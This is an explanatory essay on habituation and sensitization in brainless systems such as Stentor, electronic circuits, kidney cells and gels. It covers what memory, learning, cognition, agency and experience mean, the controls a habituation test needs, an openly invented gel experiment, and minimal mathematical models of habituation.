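# Testing Systems Without Brains for Memory and Agency: Habituation, Sensitization and the Attribution of Mind

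## Memory, learning, cognition, agency and experience: five separate claims

In habituation, a response weakens as a stimulus repeats, then recovers once the stimulus stops. Someone who moves to a flat beside a railway line soon sleeps through the night trains, and may wake to them again after a month away. In sensitization, a response grows after repeated or strong stimulation, without any learned pairing of one stimulus with another. Psychologists regard the two as the simplest forms of learning in animals. Researchers have also reported one or both in single cells, slime moulds, electronic materials and simulated ecosystems, none of which has a brain. People disagree about what these reports show, partly because they describe the results as memory, learning, cognition, agency or experience, and some of these are much stronger claims than others.

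*Stentor coeruleus*, a large, trumpet-shaped single-celled organism that lives in ponds, contracts into a ball when jolted. If the jolts continue, it contracts less and less often, and after a rest the contractions return. Smart, Shvartsman and Mönnigmann (2026), in *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales*, compare this cell with an electronic circuit containing a capacitor (which stores charge) and a diode (which lets current through in one direction). When the circuit receives a series of voltage pulses, its output falls from one pulse to the next and recovers after a pause, much as the contractions do.

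It would be natural to say that the cell has got used to the jolts, but hardly anyone would say so of the circuit. Nothing in the two records justifies describing the cell and the circuit differently, so anyone who wants to do so has to appeal to how the cell is built or to what contracting does for it.

### Memory

In this kind of work, a stimulus is a change that an experimenter imposes on a system from outside, and a response is the change in the system that the experimenter chooses to measure. Neither requires a sense organ or a muscle. In *Training Ecosystems*, Samanta, Hazan and Levin (2026) ran a computer model of two interacting species and briefly added animals to one population as the stimulus. They measured the response as the change in population size and the time the population took to return to its earlier level. They chose the strength of the stimulus and the smallest change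 that would count as a response after looking at preliminary runs. They point out that psychologists do much the same, and would not require a litre of saliva from Pavlov's dogs before counting a response. The comparison is fair, but a finding of habituation still applies only to the response that the experimenter chose to measure.

Both the cell and the circuit show history dependence, meaning that their present response depends on past inputs as well as the present one. A plain resistor does not, because the current through it depends only on the present voltage.

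Samanta and colleagues define memory as the ability to respond differently to stimuli in the future because of past exposure to them, which is nearly the same as history dependence. By that definition, a spent match would count as having a memory of being struck. Zlotnik and Vansintjan (2019), in *Memory*, define memory as the capacity to store and retrieve information, and they face the same worry that everything might qualify. They reply that memory requires one biological or chemical process to become part of another and to change both permanently. That is too strict for habituation, which wears off. A workable compromise is that a system has a memory of an input if the input leaves a state inside the system, the state outlasts the input, and some later response depends on it. In the circuit, that state is easy to identify as the voltage across the capacitor, to which Smart and colleagues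 assign the role of memory.

The match still qualifies, so memory in this sense is easy to satisfy. But a decline in responses is not enough to establish it, because the changed state has to be inside the system. If a tapping device lost force over an hour, the cell would also contract less often, with nothing stored in it. Early experiments on learning in *Paramecium*, another single-celled pond organism, had a similar problem. *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (Gershman, Balbi and colleagues, 2021) reports that one rival explanation was a change in the chemistry of the surrounding medium.

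### Learning, under two definitions

A leg muscle responds more weakly after a long climb. It carries a trace of the climb, but nobody would say that it has learned anything. Learning therefore needs more than memory, though researchers do not agree on what. Lövdén, Hansson and Voits (2026), in *Learning*, cite an earlier count of more than fifty definitions across psychology, neuroscience, behavioural ecology and computer science, and they note that several handbooks have given up on defining it. For single cells and circuits, most of the disagreement is between two definitions.

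The behavioural definition of learning is any lasting and adaptive change in an organism's behaviour that results from its experience. An observer can apply it without knowing anything about how the organism works internally. Gershman and colleagues set out this definition but object that it is too broad, particularly because it includes maturation and shifts of motivation. A young bird flies better each week partly because its muscles have grown, and an animal that has just eaten ignores food it would have taken an hour earlier. Both changes are useful and depend on what has happened to the animal.

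The usual repair is a list of exclusions. *Learning in Plants* rules out development, fatigue, adaptation and daily rhythms, as well as passing fluctuations, since a learned change must persist. Lövdén and colleagues dislike such lists because they will almost certainly be incomplete. The persistence requirement also fits habituation awkwardly, because a habituated response recovers when the stimulus stops, and if it did not recover it would not be habituation. "Lasting" can then only mean that the change outlasts each stimulus by some useful margin, which the definition does not specify.

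The informational definition comes from the part of cognitive science that treats the mind as a processor of information. On this view, a system learns when it extracts information from sensory input and stores it in memory, where it can guide behaviour at some indefinite later time. Unlike the behavioural definition, this one counts someone who memorises a telephone number but never dials it as having learned the number. Lövdén and colleagues call such learning without visible behaviour the problem of "behavioral silence". Learning is harder to prove under the informational definition. Nobody observes learning directly under either definition, but here the experimenter must also work out what information the system stored and what later draws on it, which a response curve alone does not show.

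Lövdén and colleagues try to combine the two. Under their umbrella definition, a system learns when processing information from its environment changes its properties in a way that alters both what it can do and how it reacts to that same information. They illustrate the last condition with hormones. A change in an animal's behaviour caused by a hormone is not in itself learning, but if the animal reacts differently the next time the same hormone arrives, most people would call that difference learned.

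The cell fits the behavioural definition better than the circuit does. Gershman explains in *Habituation as optimal filtering* that contraction interrupts *Stentor*'s feeding, and that the organism lives in turbulent ponds where mild disturbances of the water are common. A cell that stops contracting at harmless jolts therefore has more time to feed. The circuit is not an organism and does not benefit from a lower output voltage.

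The gap is narrower under the informational definition. The capacitor's voltage rises with each pulse and leaks away between pulses, so it tracks a weighted average of the recent input, and that average determines how much of the next pulse gets through. Whether this amounts to extracting and storing information depends on how strictly one defines "information". The same doubt applies to the cell until someone finds out what information, if any, its altered state carries. Smart and colleagues call habituation the most basic form of nonassociative learning (learning that involves no link between two events), but they still describe what counts as learning in a single cell as an open question. Two people could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether anything has learned.

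### Cognition and agency

On one common definition of cognition, anything that learns has it, so saying that a learning system also has cognition adds no new fact. Sara Shettleworth, a comparative psychologist, counts as cognition all the mechanisms that let an animal take in information about its surroundings, work on it, keep it and use it to guide what it does, and she includes learning among them. *The cognitive cell* extends this definition to bacteria.

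Under narrower definitions, showing cognition does require new evidence. Barbara Webb, one of eleven contributors to *What is cognition?* (Bayne, Brainard and colleagues, 2019), would reserve the term for the use of a model, and for behaviour such as acting towards a goal that the animal cannot currently perceive. Lars Chittka, another contributor, counts habituation as "sub-cognitive" but grants that no clear boundary separates it from cognition proper. To meet Webb's standard, an experimenter would have to put the goal out of reach of the animal's senses and see what the animal does. Adding trials to a habituation test would not help, because the stimulus is present every time the experimenter scores a response.

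Agency raises a different issue. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, start from the idea of a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in some environment. They draw three conditions from it:

- The system must mark itself off from its surroundings, without an observer to draw the line for it.
- It must be a source of activity, and not merely undergo what outside forces do to it.
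- It must regulate that activity by some norm, so that there is a difference between its going well and its going badly.

A habituation test provides no direct evidence about any of these. The experimenter delivers the stimulus and records what follows, so the test measures reactions and leaves out whatever the system might start on its own. In the circuit's case, an engineer chose the parts and decided where the device ends, which remains true even if the device contains a memory.

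A system might also be an agent without having passed any test of learning, just as a circuit might pass such a test without being an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues find genuine agency in minimal protocell-like systems, and their definition does not mention learning. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, notes that philosophers have tended to use human intentional action as their model, which makes it hard to say anything positive about more elementary forms. This difficulty has led to interest in minimal agency, the least that a system must have to count as acting for itself and not merely being acted on.

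### Experience

"Experience" has two senses, and confusing them leads to serious errors. In "learning from experience", it may mean only that something happened to the system and changed it. The other sense is felt experience, which *Phenomenal consciousness* illustrates with sensations such as the smell of coffee or the pain of a bee sting. Lövdén and colleagues avoid the word in their definition of learning because it suggests awareness, which learning does not require.

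Part of the evidence for that last point comes from animals that nobody doubts have experiences. Mammals under anaesthesia can acquire conditioned reflexes, according to *Awareness and consciousness in humans and animals*. Conditioning, in which one stimulus comes to predict another, is a more demanding form of learning than habituation. If it can occur in an anaesthetised mammal, a decline in *Stentor*'s contractions is weak evidence that the cell feels the taps, or that it once felt them and has stopped.

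Adding further responses of the same kind does not strengthen the case. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, on pain in fish, makes the point about long lists of behavioural signs: a response that fits a lack of awareness just as well as it fits awareness has little or no value as evidence, however many such responses one collects. Probability theory puts this exactly. Let H be the hypothesis that the system has experiences and E the observed response. E shifts the odds on H by the ratio

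P(E | H) / P(E | not H).

If a response is equally likely whether or not a system has experience, the likelihood ratio is 1, and observing the response doesn't change the odds that the system has experience. Observing ten such responses doesn't change them either. Nobody has measured this ratio for habituation, and a defender of cellular experience could argue that it is above 1. The defender would then have to explain why habituation is more likely in a system that feels than in one that doesn't, which is harder to explain when a circuit produces the same curve.

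Even much richer forms of learning are limited evidence of sentience. In trace conditioning, a subject learns to associate two stimuli separated by a gap, such as a tone and a puff of air at the eye a second later. Psychologists have long linked this ability to conscious perception in humans. *Animal sentience* nonetheless holds that finding it in another animal, such as the honey bee, would not by itself be very strong evidence of sentience.

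Some writers go from the first of these claims to the last much more quickly. *De-anthropomorphizing the mind* attributes cognition to every living thing and counts toxin avoidance in bacteria as a basic case of sentience. It defines sentience as both responding differently to good and bad conditions and having subjective experience. A microscope can show the avoidance but not the experience, and the definition includes no argument for inferring experience from avoidance.

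### Why researchers begin with habituation

Much work starts with habituation tests for practical reasons, even though a positive result establishes little. The tests need no language, reward or earlier training, only a stimulus that the experimenter can repeat and a response that someone can measure.

Habituation and sensitization involve only one type of event, while other tests of learning require much more. Pavlovian conditioning requires a second stimulus that already attracts or repels the subject, and researchers may not know of one for an unfamiliar organism. A Skinner box, the chamber in which a rat presses a lever for food, requires a subject that can work a lever and has learned to do so before the experiment begins. *Behaviorist approaches to investigating memory and learning* (Abramson and Levin, 2021) therefore recommends surveying a new kind of organism's abilities by starting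 with the simplest forms of learning and working up.

Their approach is behaviourist, meaning that it considers only what a subject observably does and assumes nothing about how the subject is built. Experimenters can therefore use the same protocol on a plant, a slime mould or an organism built in a laboratory, without having to argue about what cognition is. For the same reason, the protocol cannot distinguish *Stentor* from the circuit, since it gives the same result for any two systems that behave alike. Anyone who thinks that construction matters needs other evidence.

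Abramson and Levin call such subjects "unconventional systems", including single cells, slime moulds, plants and robots with living parts. The term is useful for any system that people have not traditionally thought of as cognitive, including materials, ecosystems and programs. Whether a system counts as unconventional therefore depends on past opinion. Early in the twentieth century, for example, biologists argued over whether single cells could learn at all. According to Gershman and colleagues, the view that prevailed was that single cells could habituate but could not be conditioned.

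Chris Reid, who studies slime moulds, says in The Transmitter's *Cognition in brainless organisms is redefining what it means to learn* that the field has broadened its view of who and what can have cognition within about fifteen years. The same article quotes a psychologist who defines learning as a change in how the nervous system works, and a biologist who holds that "all life is cognitive". Before any experiment, the first position rules out learning in *Stentor* and the second grants it cognition.

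The systems labelled unconventional have no physical feature in common. A slime mould is alive and has to feed itself, so it has more in common with a rat than with a capacitor. A result from one unconventional system is therefore not, by itself, a reason to expect the same result from another.

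## Habituation: its ten hallmarks and the controls a test needs

Psychologists had a purely behavioural test for habituation long before anyone applied it to circuits. In 1966 Richard Thompson and William Spencer reviewed the animal experiments and listed nine features found in a variety of species. Davis and Egger, in *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates*, credit that review with giving researchers in different fields an explicit definition to check their own subjects against. Thompson and Spencer had studied a leg reflex in cats whose spinal cord they had cut off from the brain, so their definition did not require a working brain.

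In August 2007, a group of researchers who study habituation in many species met to revisit the list of its nine hallmarks. They made substantial changes to only a few, usually to add information, and added a tenth, on long-lasting habituation (Rankin et al., 2009, *Habituation revisited*).

### The ten hallmarks

Davis and Egger illustrate habituation with a cat that hears a bell. The same cat, with some invented numbers, can illustrate the whole list.

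1. Decline. The cat swings its head round at the first ring, and by the twentieth it only moves an ear. The drop is usually steep at first and shallower later, until the response levels off.
2. Spontaneous recovery. After an hour of silence the cat turns its head again.
3. Potentiation of habituation. After the response has recovered, a second series of rings works faster than the first did. The cat now stops turning after eight rings.
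4. Frequency sensitivity. Rings five seconds apart reduce the response faster or further than rings a minute apart. The response also recovers sooner after the rapid series.
5. Intensity sensitivity. A faint bell loses its effect quickly, while a fire alarm may make the cat turn every time.
6. Subliminal accumulation. Stimuli can go on having an effect after the response has stopped changing. If the bell rings a hundred more times after the cat has stopped turning, the cat takes longer to recover.
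7. Stimulus specificity. A cat that ignores the bell still turns towards a whistle. Thompson and Spencer described the other side of this, generalisation: the cat will also tend to ignore a second bell that sounds like the first. Both are matters of degree.
8. Dishabituation. A mouse runs past, and at the next ring the cat turns towards the bell again. Only the response to the bell counts here, since any cat will turn towards a mouse.
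9. Habituation of dishabituation. If mice keep running past, each one restores less of the response to the bell.
10. Long-term habituation. Some schedules have effects that last for hours, days or weeks. A cat that has heard the bell every day for a week may hardly turn at the first ring of the following week.

Smart and colleagues restate eight of the ten hallmarks as mathematical conditions and warn against treating the list as a definitive checklist. They consider only decline and recovery necessary, so a system can habituate without showing any of the other eight. These two are not sufficient, because a climber's leg muscle also shows both as it tires and recovers. Psychologists count a decline as habituation only after ruling out fatigue and sensory adaptation, a loss of sensitivity in the receptor.

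Of the other hallmarks, specificity and dishabituation strengthen the case most, because they count against particular rival explanations. Potentiation, accumulation and long-term habituation show that something in the system keeps changing, or stays changed, when the response alone would suggest otherwise.

### Scoring the hallmarks

Researchers sometimes report how many hallmarks a system has shown, and these totals need checking. In *Analysis of Habituation Learning in Mealworm Pupae (Tenebrio molitor)*, Bernal-Gamboa, García-Salazar and Gámez (2021) taped beetle pupae to a foam platform, shone a steady light on them for 13 minutes and counted each pupa's abdominal contractions, which became rarer. One group of 13 pupae then stayed under the light, and their contractions did not increase. Another group spent 60 minutes in the dark before the light came back on, and two more groups went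 straight to either a flashing light or vibration. Contractions increased in all three of these groups.

The researchers credit the pupae with six hallmarks. A stricter count would be three, because the data support only decline, recovery and specificity. Dishabituation is unsupported because the pupae that received the vibration never received the steady light again, so nobody knows whether their response to it had returned. For intensity sensitivity, the researchers compare the light with the vibration, but these have no common scale of intensity. For subliminal accumulation, they cite a further drop in response among pupae that stayed under the same stimulus. However, their own analysis found no reliable change over those minutes, and the hallmark mainly concerns how long recovery takes afterwards.

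The direction of an effect matters too. In *Optogenetically induced cellular habituation in non-neuronal cells* (2020), Bonzanni, Rouleau and colleagues gave human kidney cells a light-sensitive channel, so each flash of light shifted the voltage across the cell's membrane. The shift shrank with repeated flashes and returned to full size after about 27 seconds of rest.

These cells fit the frequency hallmark, which requires a faster decline at a higher frequency, if the decline is measured in seconds but not if it is measured in flashes. The time constant, a standard measure of how quickly an exponential curve falls, was 2.66 flashes (about 5.3 seconds) at one flash every two seconds and 4.70 flashes (about 2.4 seconds) at two flashes per second. Contrary to the intensity hallmark, the response declined more slowly and by a smaller amount in the dimmest light than in the brightest, with time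 constants of about 10.5 and 3.4 flashes. Almost any system responds differently to different intensities, so the experimenter has to fix the unit and the expected direction in advance.

Even when scored correctly, a response curve may not show which schedule produces more habituation. Davis and Egger describe startle experiments in which animals' responses fell faster when the stimuli came at short intervals, consistent with the list. But when the experimenters later tested all the animals at the same interval, those trained at long intervals had lost more of their response. The results for intensity reversed in the same way, and animals trained with strong stimuli had lost more of their response when all were given the same test.

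Whatever an animal has learned, it tends to respond more weakly soon after the previous stimulus, which exaggerates the decline in response during rapid training. Davis and Egger conclude that researchers studying habituation must distinguish performance during training from what the animal has learned, as they do with other forms of learning. *Habituation: It's not what you think it is* likewise calls it essential to use the same test procedure when comparing training schedules.

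### Rival explanations of a falling response

The simplest alternative to habituation is drift in the apparatus. A tapping arm works loose or a lamp dims as it warms up, and the response shrinks although the system has not changed. Measuring the stimulus on every trial reveals these faults. An untreated sample, which sits in the apparatus and receives no stimulus until the end, reveals changes that come with time, such as a dish drying out. Changing the frequency of the stimuli also helps, because a process that depends only on elapsed time follows the same curve over time whether the stimuli come every ten seconds or every minute. None of these controls can detect a recording device that wears out with use, so the experimenter also has to run the test with something inert in the system's place.

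A rest helps to distinguish habituation from damage, since torn tissue or a burnt electrode does not mend in an hour. It does not distinguish habituation from fatigue, because a tired muscle also recovers with rest, although Bonzanni and colleagues write that reversibility separates the two. A failure to recover is ambiguous as well, because long-term habituation can last for weeks. If the system does not recover but still responds fully to a new stimulus, general damage is an unlikely explanation.

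In fatigue, the part that produces the response can no longer do so fully. The usual control is a second stimulus that produces the same response. *Learning in Plants* describes an early experiment on *Mimosa*, a plant whose leaflets fold when touched. After the leaflets had stopped folding under drops of water, a finger still made them fold, so they had not lost the ability. But a finger may press harder than a drop, and a partly tired leaflet might still fold under the harder push. The experimenter can address this by choosing a second stimulus that produced a response of the same size before training, a control that Davis and Egger mention for the cat.

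*Learning in Plants* also recommends presenting the original stimulus again after the second one. If the original response has returned, the system has dishabituated. Simple fatigue cannot explain this recovery, because responding to the second stimulus should have left the system more tired.

An experimenter can conclude much less from a failure to dishabituate. Stahlman and colleagues (2011) tested hermit crabs that had stopped withdrawing from a visual predator. A 10-second noise at 89 decibels did not bring the withdrawal back, but a 50-second noise at 95 decibels did. From the first experiment alone, they could easily have concluded that the crabs did not dishabituate. A recovered response is also ambiguous, because the strong stimulus may have undone the habituation or increased responses in general while leaving the habituation in place.

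Sensory adaptation is harder to exclude than fatigue. Bernal-Gamboa and colleagues argue that adaptation can hardly explain their results, because pupae that had stopped responding to light still contracted under vibration. But vibration presumably acts through different receptors, so pupae would have contracted under vibration even if their light receptors had lost sensitivity. The light also stayed on throughout, which gave those receptors no chance to recover.

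*Learning in Plants* recommends leaving enough time between stimuli for adaptation to wear off, or testing the response some time after training. Both methods rely on adaptation fading faster than habituation, which an experimenter can't assume in an unfamiliar system. Long intervals between stimuli can also weaken the habituation the experimenter is looking for.

The most direct control is to measure the input stage. Davis and Egger explain that after the cat has stopped turning, the bell still produces the same electrical activity early in the auditory pathway. Bonzanni and colleagues made a similar check on their kidney cells. The current through the light-sensitive channel did not fall significantly over repeated flashes, so the decline had to come from a later stage. This control requires the experimenter to know which part of the system is the input stage.

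The last rival explanation, depletion of a resource, may be what habituation consists of in some animals. Davis and Egger report that where researchers could study habituation at the level of cells, in invertebrates and isolated spinal cords, the decline seemed to come from nerve cells releasing less transmitter, the chemical by which one nerve cell acts on the next. They add that the mechanism behind this drop was still unknown. If the cells simply ran short of transmitter, that would be depletion, but most researchers would probably still call it habituation, even though they describe a muscle that runs short of fuel as tired.

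The label therefore depends on where the shortage occurs between stimulus and response. In a gel, the same material may both take in the stimulus and produce the response. If so, it is unclear what it would mean to call a shortage fatigue, adaptation or habituation.

Changing the stimulation frequency can at least test the simplest kind of depletion, in which the response draws on a single store. Rapid stimulation should drain that store further, so it should take longer to refill. Under the frequency hallmark, however, the response recovers sooner after rapid stimulation. This counts against a single store but does not rule out a store with a slow reserve behind it, because widely spaced stimuli produce larger responses and so may take more out of the reserve in total.

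### A protocol for an unfamiliar system

Abramson and Levin wrote a primer for laboratories that build new organisms and have no experience of behavioural research. It can supply much of a protocol for testing an unfamiliar system. The reference systems and the preregistered rule below add to their advice.

1. Survey the system. Abramson and Levin recommend a "behavioral catalog", for which the researcher tries several kinds of stimulus, such as light, vibration and magnetic fields, each over a range of intensities, and records the reactions in detail. They allow experiments without control groups at this stage, but not in the formal phase.
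2. Choose one stimulus and one response before running any repeated series. Otherwise the experimenter can measure twenty things and report the one that happened to fall.
3. Find the threshold, the weakest stimulus that reliably produces the response, using samples that will take no part in the main experiment. A stimulus far above the threshold may produce no decline, and one just above it may fail by chance.
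4. Fix the interval and the length of the series. The response has to finish before the next stimulus arrives. A *Mimosa* leaf takes about 15 minutes to recover, and a leaflet that is still folded cannot fold again, so taps a minute apart would produce an apparent decline at the second tap. The series can end after a set number of stimuli or at a criterion, such as Abramson and Levin's example of ten consecutive failures to respond.
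5. Set aside untreated samples. They spend the same time in the same apparatus without the stimulus.
6. Run reference systems, which nobody thinks can learn, through the same schedule and score them by the same rule.
7. Test recovery, specificity and dishabituation, using separate groups where one test would disturb another. Include a group that receives nothing in place of the second stimulus, because the pause alone may restore part of the response.
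8. Preregister the classification rule. Before the main experiment, the researchers lodge a dated public record of how large a decline or recovery has to be and which pattern of results will receive which verdict. "Undecided" should be one of the verdicts.

A laboratory needs two kinds of reference system as negative controls. The first is inert, such as a spring, and should show no decline. If it does, the fault is in the apparatus. The second runs down with use, such as an old torch battery. Its light dims with each burst of use and recovers a little after a rest, so it shows both of the necessary hallmarks, decline and recovery. If the rule classifies the battery as habituating, the researchers can either tighten the rule or accept that the word applies to batteries and claim no more for the new system than they would for a battery.

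Abramson and Levin also want researchers to publish the results of individual subjects, and they object to discarding outliers. Individual results matter for habituation because averaging can produce a curve that no subject shows. If ten cells each stop responding abruptly, but at different times, their average response declines gradually.

A system may fail a test only because it is in the wrong apparatus. Crabs, for example, were poor at learning to press a lever when clamps held them in place, but learned well when experimenters put them in a small box instead.

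### An invented case: a gel that contracts under voltage

Suppose a strip of gel lies in salt water and shortens when a one-second voltage pulse passes through it. Researchers first try pulses of 0.5 to 5 volts on six pilot strips. They find a threshold of 1.5 volts and choose 3 volts for training, which shortens a fresh strip by 1.00 mm. The strip returns to its full length within 12 seconds, so they set the interval between pulses at 30 seconds. For the second stimulus, they use a jet of warm water and adjust its temperature until it also shortens a fresh strip by 1.00 mm.

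Twenty strips then receive 40 pulses each over 20 minutes. Their average contraction falls from 1.00 to 0.40 mm over the first 30 pulses and stays there. Ten untreated strips lie in identical baths for the same 20 minutes and then receive one pulse. The inert reference is a steel spring, which an electromagnet on the same power supply stretches by 1.00 mm at each pulse in front of the same camera. A battery-powered lamp, switched on for one second every 30 seconds, is the reference that runs down.

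The laboratory first checks the spring and the untreated strips. If the spring's movement also falls to 0.40 mm, the power supply or the camera is at fault and the experiment provides no evidence about the gel. If the untreated strips contract by only 0.40 mm at their first pulse, the gel deteriorates in the bath even without pulses. If the spring stays at 1.00 mm and the untreated strips contract by 0.99 mm, the pulses caused the decline.

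Thirty seconds after the last training pulse, ten of the trained strips receive the warm jet, and 30 seconds later they receive another 3-volt pulse. The other ten receive only the 3-volt pulse, at the same moment, and contract by 0.42 mm. These ten then rest for 60 minutes and receive a final pulse.

The laboratory has preregistered four thresholds, which at least eight strips in a group of ten must meet:

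- Decline: the contraction falls by at least 30 per cent.
- Recovery: the strip regains at least half of the loss after the rest.
- Specificity: the jet produces a contraction of at least 0.80 mm.
- Dishabituation: the pulse after the jet produces a contraction at least 0.20 mm larger than the 0.42 mm average of the strips that received no jet.

A verdict of habituation requires the first three. Some possible results, as average contractions in millimetres, are:

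| Warm jet | Pulse after the jet | Pulse after 60 minutes' rest | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | No habituation. The loss is general and lasting, and damage is the likeliest cause. |
| 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.97 | No habituation. The loss is reversible but affects every contraction, as in fatigue. |
| 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.41 | Undecided between long-term habituation and corroded electrodes. Repeat after a day's rest, with new electrodes. |
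| 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.97 | Habituation, with no evidence of dishabituation. A stronger jet might still produce it. |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.97 | Habituation, with provisional dishabituation. |

The rule has to include specificity because the battery-powered lamp could pass a test of decline and recovery alone. The laboratory can test for specificity by connecting a small motor to the run-down battery. If the motor also turns weakly, the loss is general, and the rule correctly excludes habituation.

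The last row lists dishabituation as provisional because warm water may enlarge any contraction that follows it. To check, the laboratory applies the warm jet to ten fresh strips and then gives them a 3-volt pulse. The jet raised a trained strip's contraction from 0.42 to 0.75 mm. If it raises a fresh strip's contraction by about as much, from 1.00 to 1.35 mm, a general boost explains the result. If the fresh strips still contract by 1.00 mm, the jet has acted on whatever the training changed.

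A shortage of ions near the electrodes could still explain the last two rows of the table. It would weaken the response to voltage but not the response to warmth, and a rest would reverse it. To test this, the laboratory trains two more groups with 40 pulses each, one at 15-second intervals and the other at 60-second intervals, then gives both groups a single pulse every five minutes to track their recovery.

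Suppose the response of the rapidly trained strips falls to 0.30 mm and takes 20 minutes to return to 0.90 mm, while that of the slowly trained strips falls only to 0.55 mm and takes 35 minutes. The gel then shows both parts of the frequency hallmark, and a single store of ions that refills at a steady rate cannot explain this pattern. If the rapidly trained strips instead take longer to recover, a single store may explain the decline. The gel would still meet the preregistered rule for habituation, and the laboratory should report the likely ion shortage with that verdict.

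## How little machinery habituation requires

If a gel passes the test for habituation, how simple could it be inside? Smart and colleagues approach this kind of question by rewriting the verbal hallmarks of habituation as inequalities and looking for the smallest system that satisfies them. They treat the hallmarks as a specification for building a system that habituates, rather than fitting a model to one animal's data.

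In their set-up, the stimulus is a train of identical pulses, one every T seconds, and the response is some output that varies over time. They keep only the highest value that the output reaches in each period and write it y[k], counting from k = 0. The two necessary hallmarks then become:

- Decline: for some pulse train, y[k+1] ≤ y[k] for every k, and the first few responses each fall strictly below the one before.
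- Recovery: after a response y[k], there is some number m of missed pulses after which the next response is larger than y[k].

They also assume that the output is bounded and never negative, like concentrations and the firing rates of nerve cells.

These conditions set no minimum size for the drop or the recovery. A response that drops from 1.00 to 0.98 and returns to 0.99 meets both, and one suitable pulse train is enough. The conditions are also too strict for noisy data, since a single response slightly larger than the last one breaks the first inequality. Smart and colleagues leave open how to restate them for noisy systems, so a laboratory still needs thresholds like those in the gel experiment. For frequency, they compare responses pulse by pulse and not second by second, and the result for the kidney cells depended on which of these units was used.

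### Why a linear system cannot habituate

The simplest systems in control theory are linear and time-invariant. In a linear system, the response to two inputs together is the sum of the responses to each alone. In a time-invariant system, delaying the input by a minute delays the response by a minute and changes nothing else. Smart, Shvartsman and Mönnigmann (2024), in *A minimal dynamical system and analog circuit for non-associative learning*, prove that no such system can habituate if its output cannot go below zero. Their proof compares whole trains of pulses, but a version with single pulses is shorter:

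1. Start with the system at rest and its output at zero, then give it one pulse. The output rises to a peak, say 1.0, and may take several periods to die away, but it never goes below zero.
2. By time invariance, a pulse given one period later, on its own, would produce the same curve one period later, again with a peak of 1.0.
3. By linearity, the output when both pulses occur is the sum of the two curves.
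4. When the second curve peaks, the output is therefore 1.0 plus whatever remains of the first curve. That remainder cannot be negative, so the second peak is at least 1.0.
5. With a third pulse, the output at each moment equals the output one period earlier plus what is left of the first pulse. The same holds for every later pulse, so the peaks can stay level or grow but never fall.

The proof assumes that the output cannot fall below zero. For the second peak to drop to 0.7, the first pulse alone would have to leave the output at −0.3 at that moment, and some linear systems do this. Smart and colleagues give the example of a heavily damped mass on a spring, with a push as the stimulus and the mass's velocity as the response. After a push, the spring slowly pulls the mass back, so its velocity is negative when the next push arrives, and the next peak is lower. The claim that linear systems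 cannot habituate therefore holds only when the output cannot change sign.

The theorem excludes few real objects, because most materials respond in proportion to the stimulus only over a limited range. Beyond that range they saturate, stick or start to conduct. A nonlinear system can be as simple as a valve that opens in one direction.

### One variable that fills and leaks

*Minimal motifs for habituating systems*, by Smart, Shvartsman and Mönnigmann (2024), presents a model that habituates with a single internal variable. Others had already looked for a general account of habituation. *On the Generalization of Habituation* (2019) describes it through five elements that any system might have, and Gershman derives it from optimal filtering.

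Smart and colleagues begin with an output equal to the stimulus u multiplied by a "receptivity" between 0 and 1. If receptivity simply decays with time, the responses decline. But they never recover, because the decay continues whether or not the pulses do. Receptivity therefore has to depend on recent input, and the model needs a variable x to keep track of it:

dx/dt = βu − αx

Here β sets how fast the stimulus fills x, and α sets how fast x leaks away. It behaves like a bath with the plug out, in which the water rises while the tap runs and drains when it stops. Engineers call such a variable a leaky integrator. The output is then

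y = u / (1 + x^N),

where N sets how sharply x reduces the response. When x is zero the whole stimulus gets through, and when x is large almost none does. The equation for x is linear, so the necessary nonlinearity is all in the second equation, the readout. Its exact form is not critical, provided that it passes the stimulus when x is low, reduces it when x is high and stays non-negative.

When N = 1 and brief pulses of strength 1 arrive once a minute, each pulse adds 1 to x, and x then halves before the next pulse. The response to a pulse depends on the value of x just before it.

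| Pulse | x just before | Response, 1/(1 + x) | x just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.53 | 1.875 |
| After many | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

The response levels off at 0.5 because by then x loses in the minute between pulses exactly what each pulse adds. If the pulses come two minutes apart, x falls to a quarter of its value between them, and the response goes from 1 to 0.80 to 0.76 and levels off at 0.75. More frequent pulses therefore produce a deeper decline, which is the first half of the frequency hallmark.

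Now suppose the one-minute pulses stop after the response has fallen to 0.5. The response recovers without any extra part, because x leaks away by itself. Two minutes after the last pulse, x is 0.5 and a test pulse produces a response of 0.67. If the test pulse came after three minutes instead, the response would be 0.80, after four 0.89 and after six 0.97.

If a second series starts after four minutes, its first three responses are 0.89, 0.64 and 0.56, compared with 1, 0.67 and 0.57 in the first series. This satisfies the formal version of potentiation, but only because x has not fully decayed after the first series. After an hour's rest, the two series would be practically identical. Researchers disagree about whether such a residual effect is true potentiation.

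### Hallmarks that need more parts

According to the second half of the frequency hallmark, the response should recover sooner after frequent pulses than after infrequent ones. In the one-variable model, it recovers later. After many pulses one minute apart, x is 2 and the response takes 5.2 minutes to return to 0.95. After many pulses two minutes apart, x is only 1.33 and the response takes 4.7 minutes.

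Smart and colleagues solve this by connecting two units in series, an idea they take from John Staddon, who modelled habituation in the 1990s. The first unit's output feeds the second, which leaks much more slowly. Frequent pulses fill the first unit, so little gets through to the second, and the system recovers soon after the first unit drains. Widely spaced pulses get through and fill the second unit, which then takes a long time to drain.

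For example, let N = 2 and let each pulse add 4 to the first unit, which halves every minute as before. Once the responses have settled, the first unit passes on 6 per cent of each pulse when pulses come every minute and 36 per cent when they come every two minutes. In an hour, the second unit receives the equivalent of about 3.5 full pulses on the faster schedule and 10.8 on the slower one. Two units are enough only with suitable settings. With N = 1 and each pulse adding 1, the totals would be 30 and 22.5, and the system would still recover more slowly after frequent pulses.

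The model also gets intensity the wrong way round. If a pulse is twice as strong, it adds 2 to x, and the response settles at a third of its first value, where a pulse of strength 1 settles at half. The hallmark requires strong stimuli to lose less of their effect. Smart and colleagues therefore add a nonlinearity at the input, so that x receives

h(u) = 2u / (1 + u²)

in place of u. Pulses of strength 1, 2 and 3 then add 1, 0.8 and 0.6 to x, and the responses settle at 50, 56 and 62.5 per cent of their first values. The correction works only over a limited range, because a pulse of strength 0.5 also adds 0.8 and so declines less than a pulse of strength 1.

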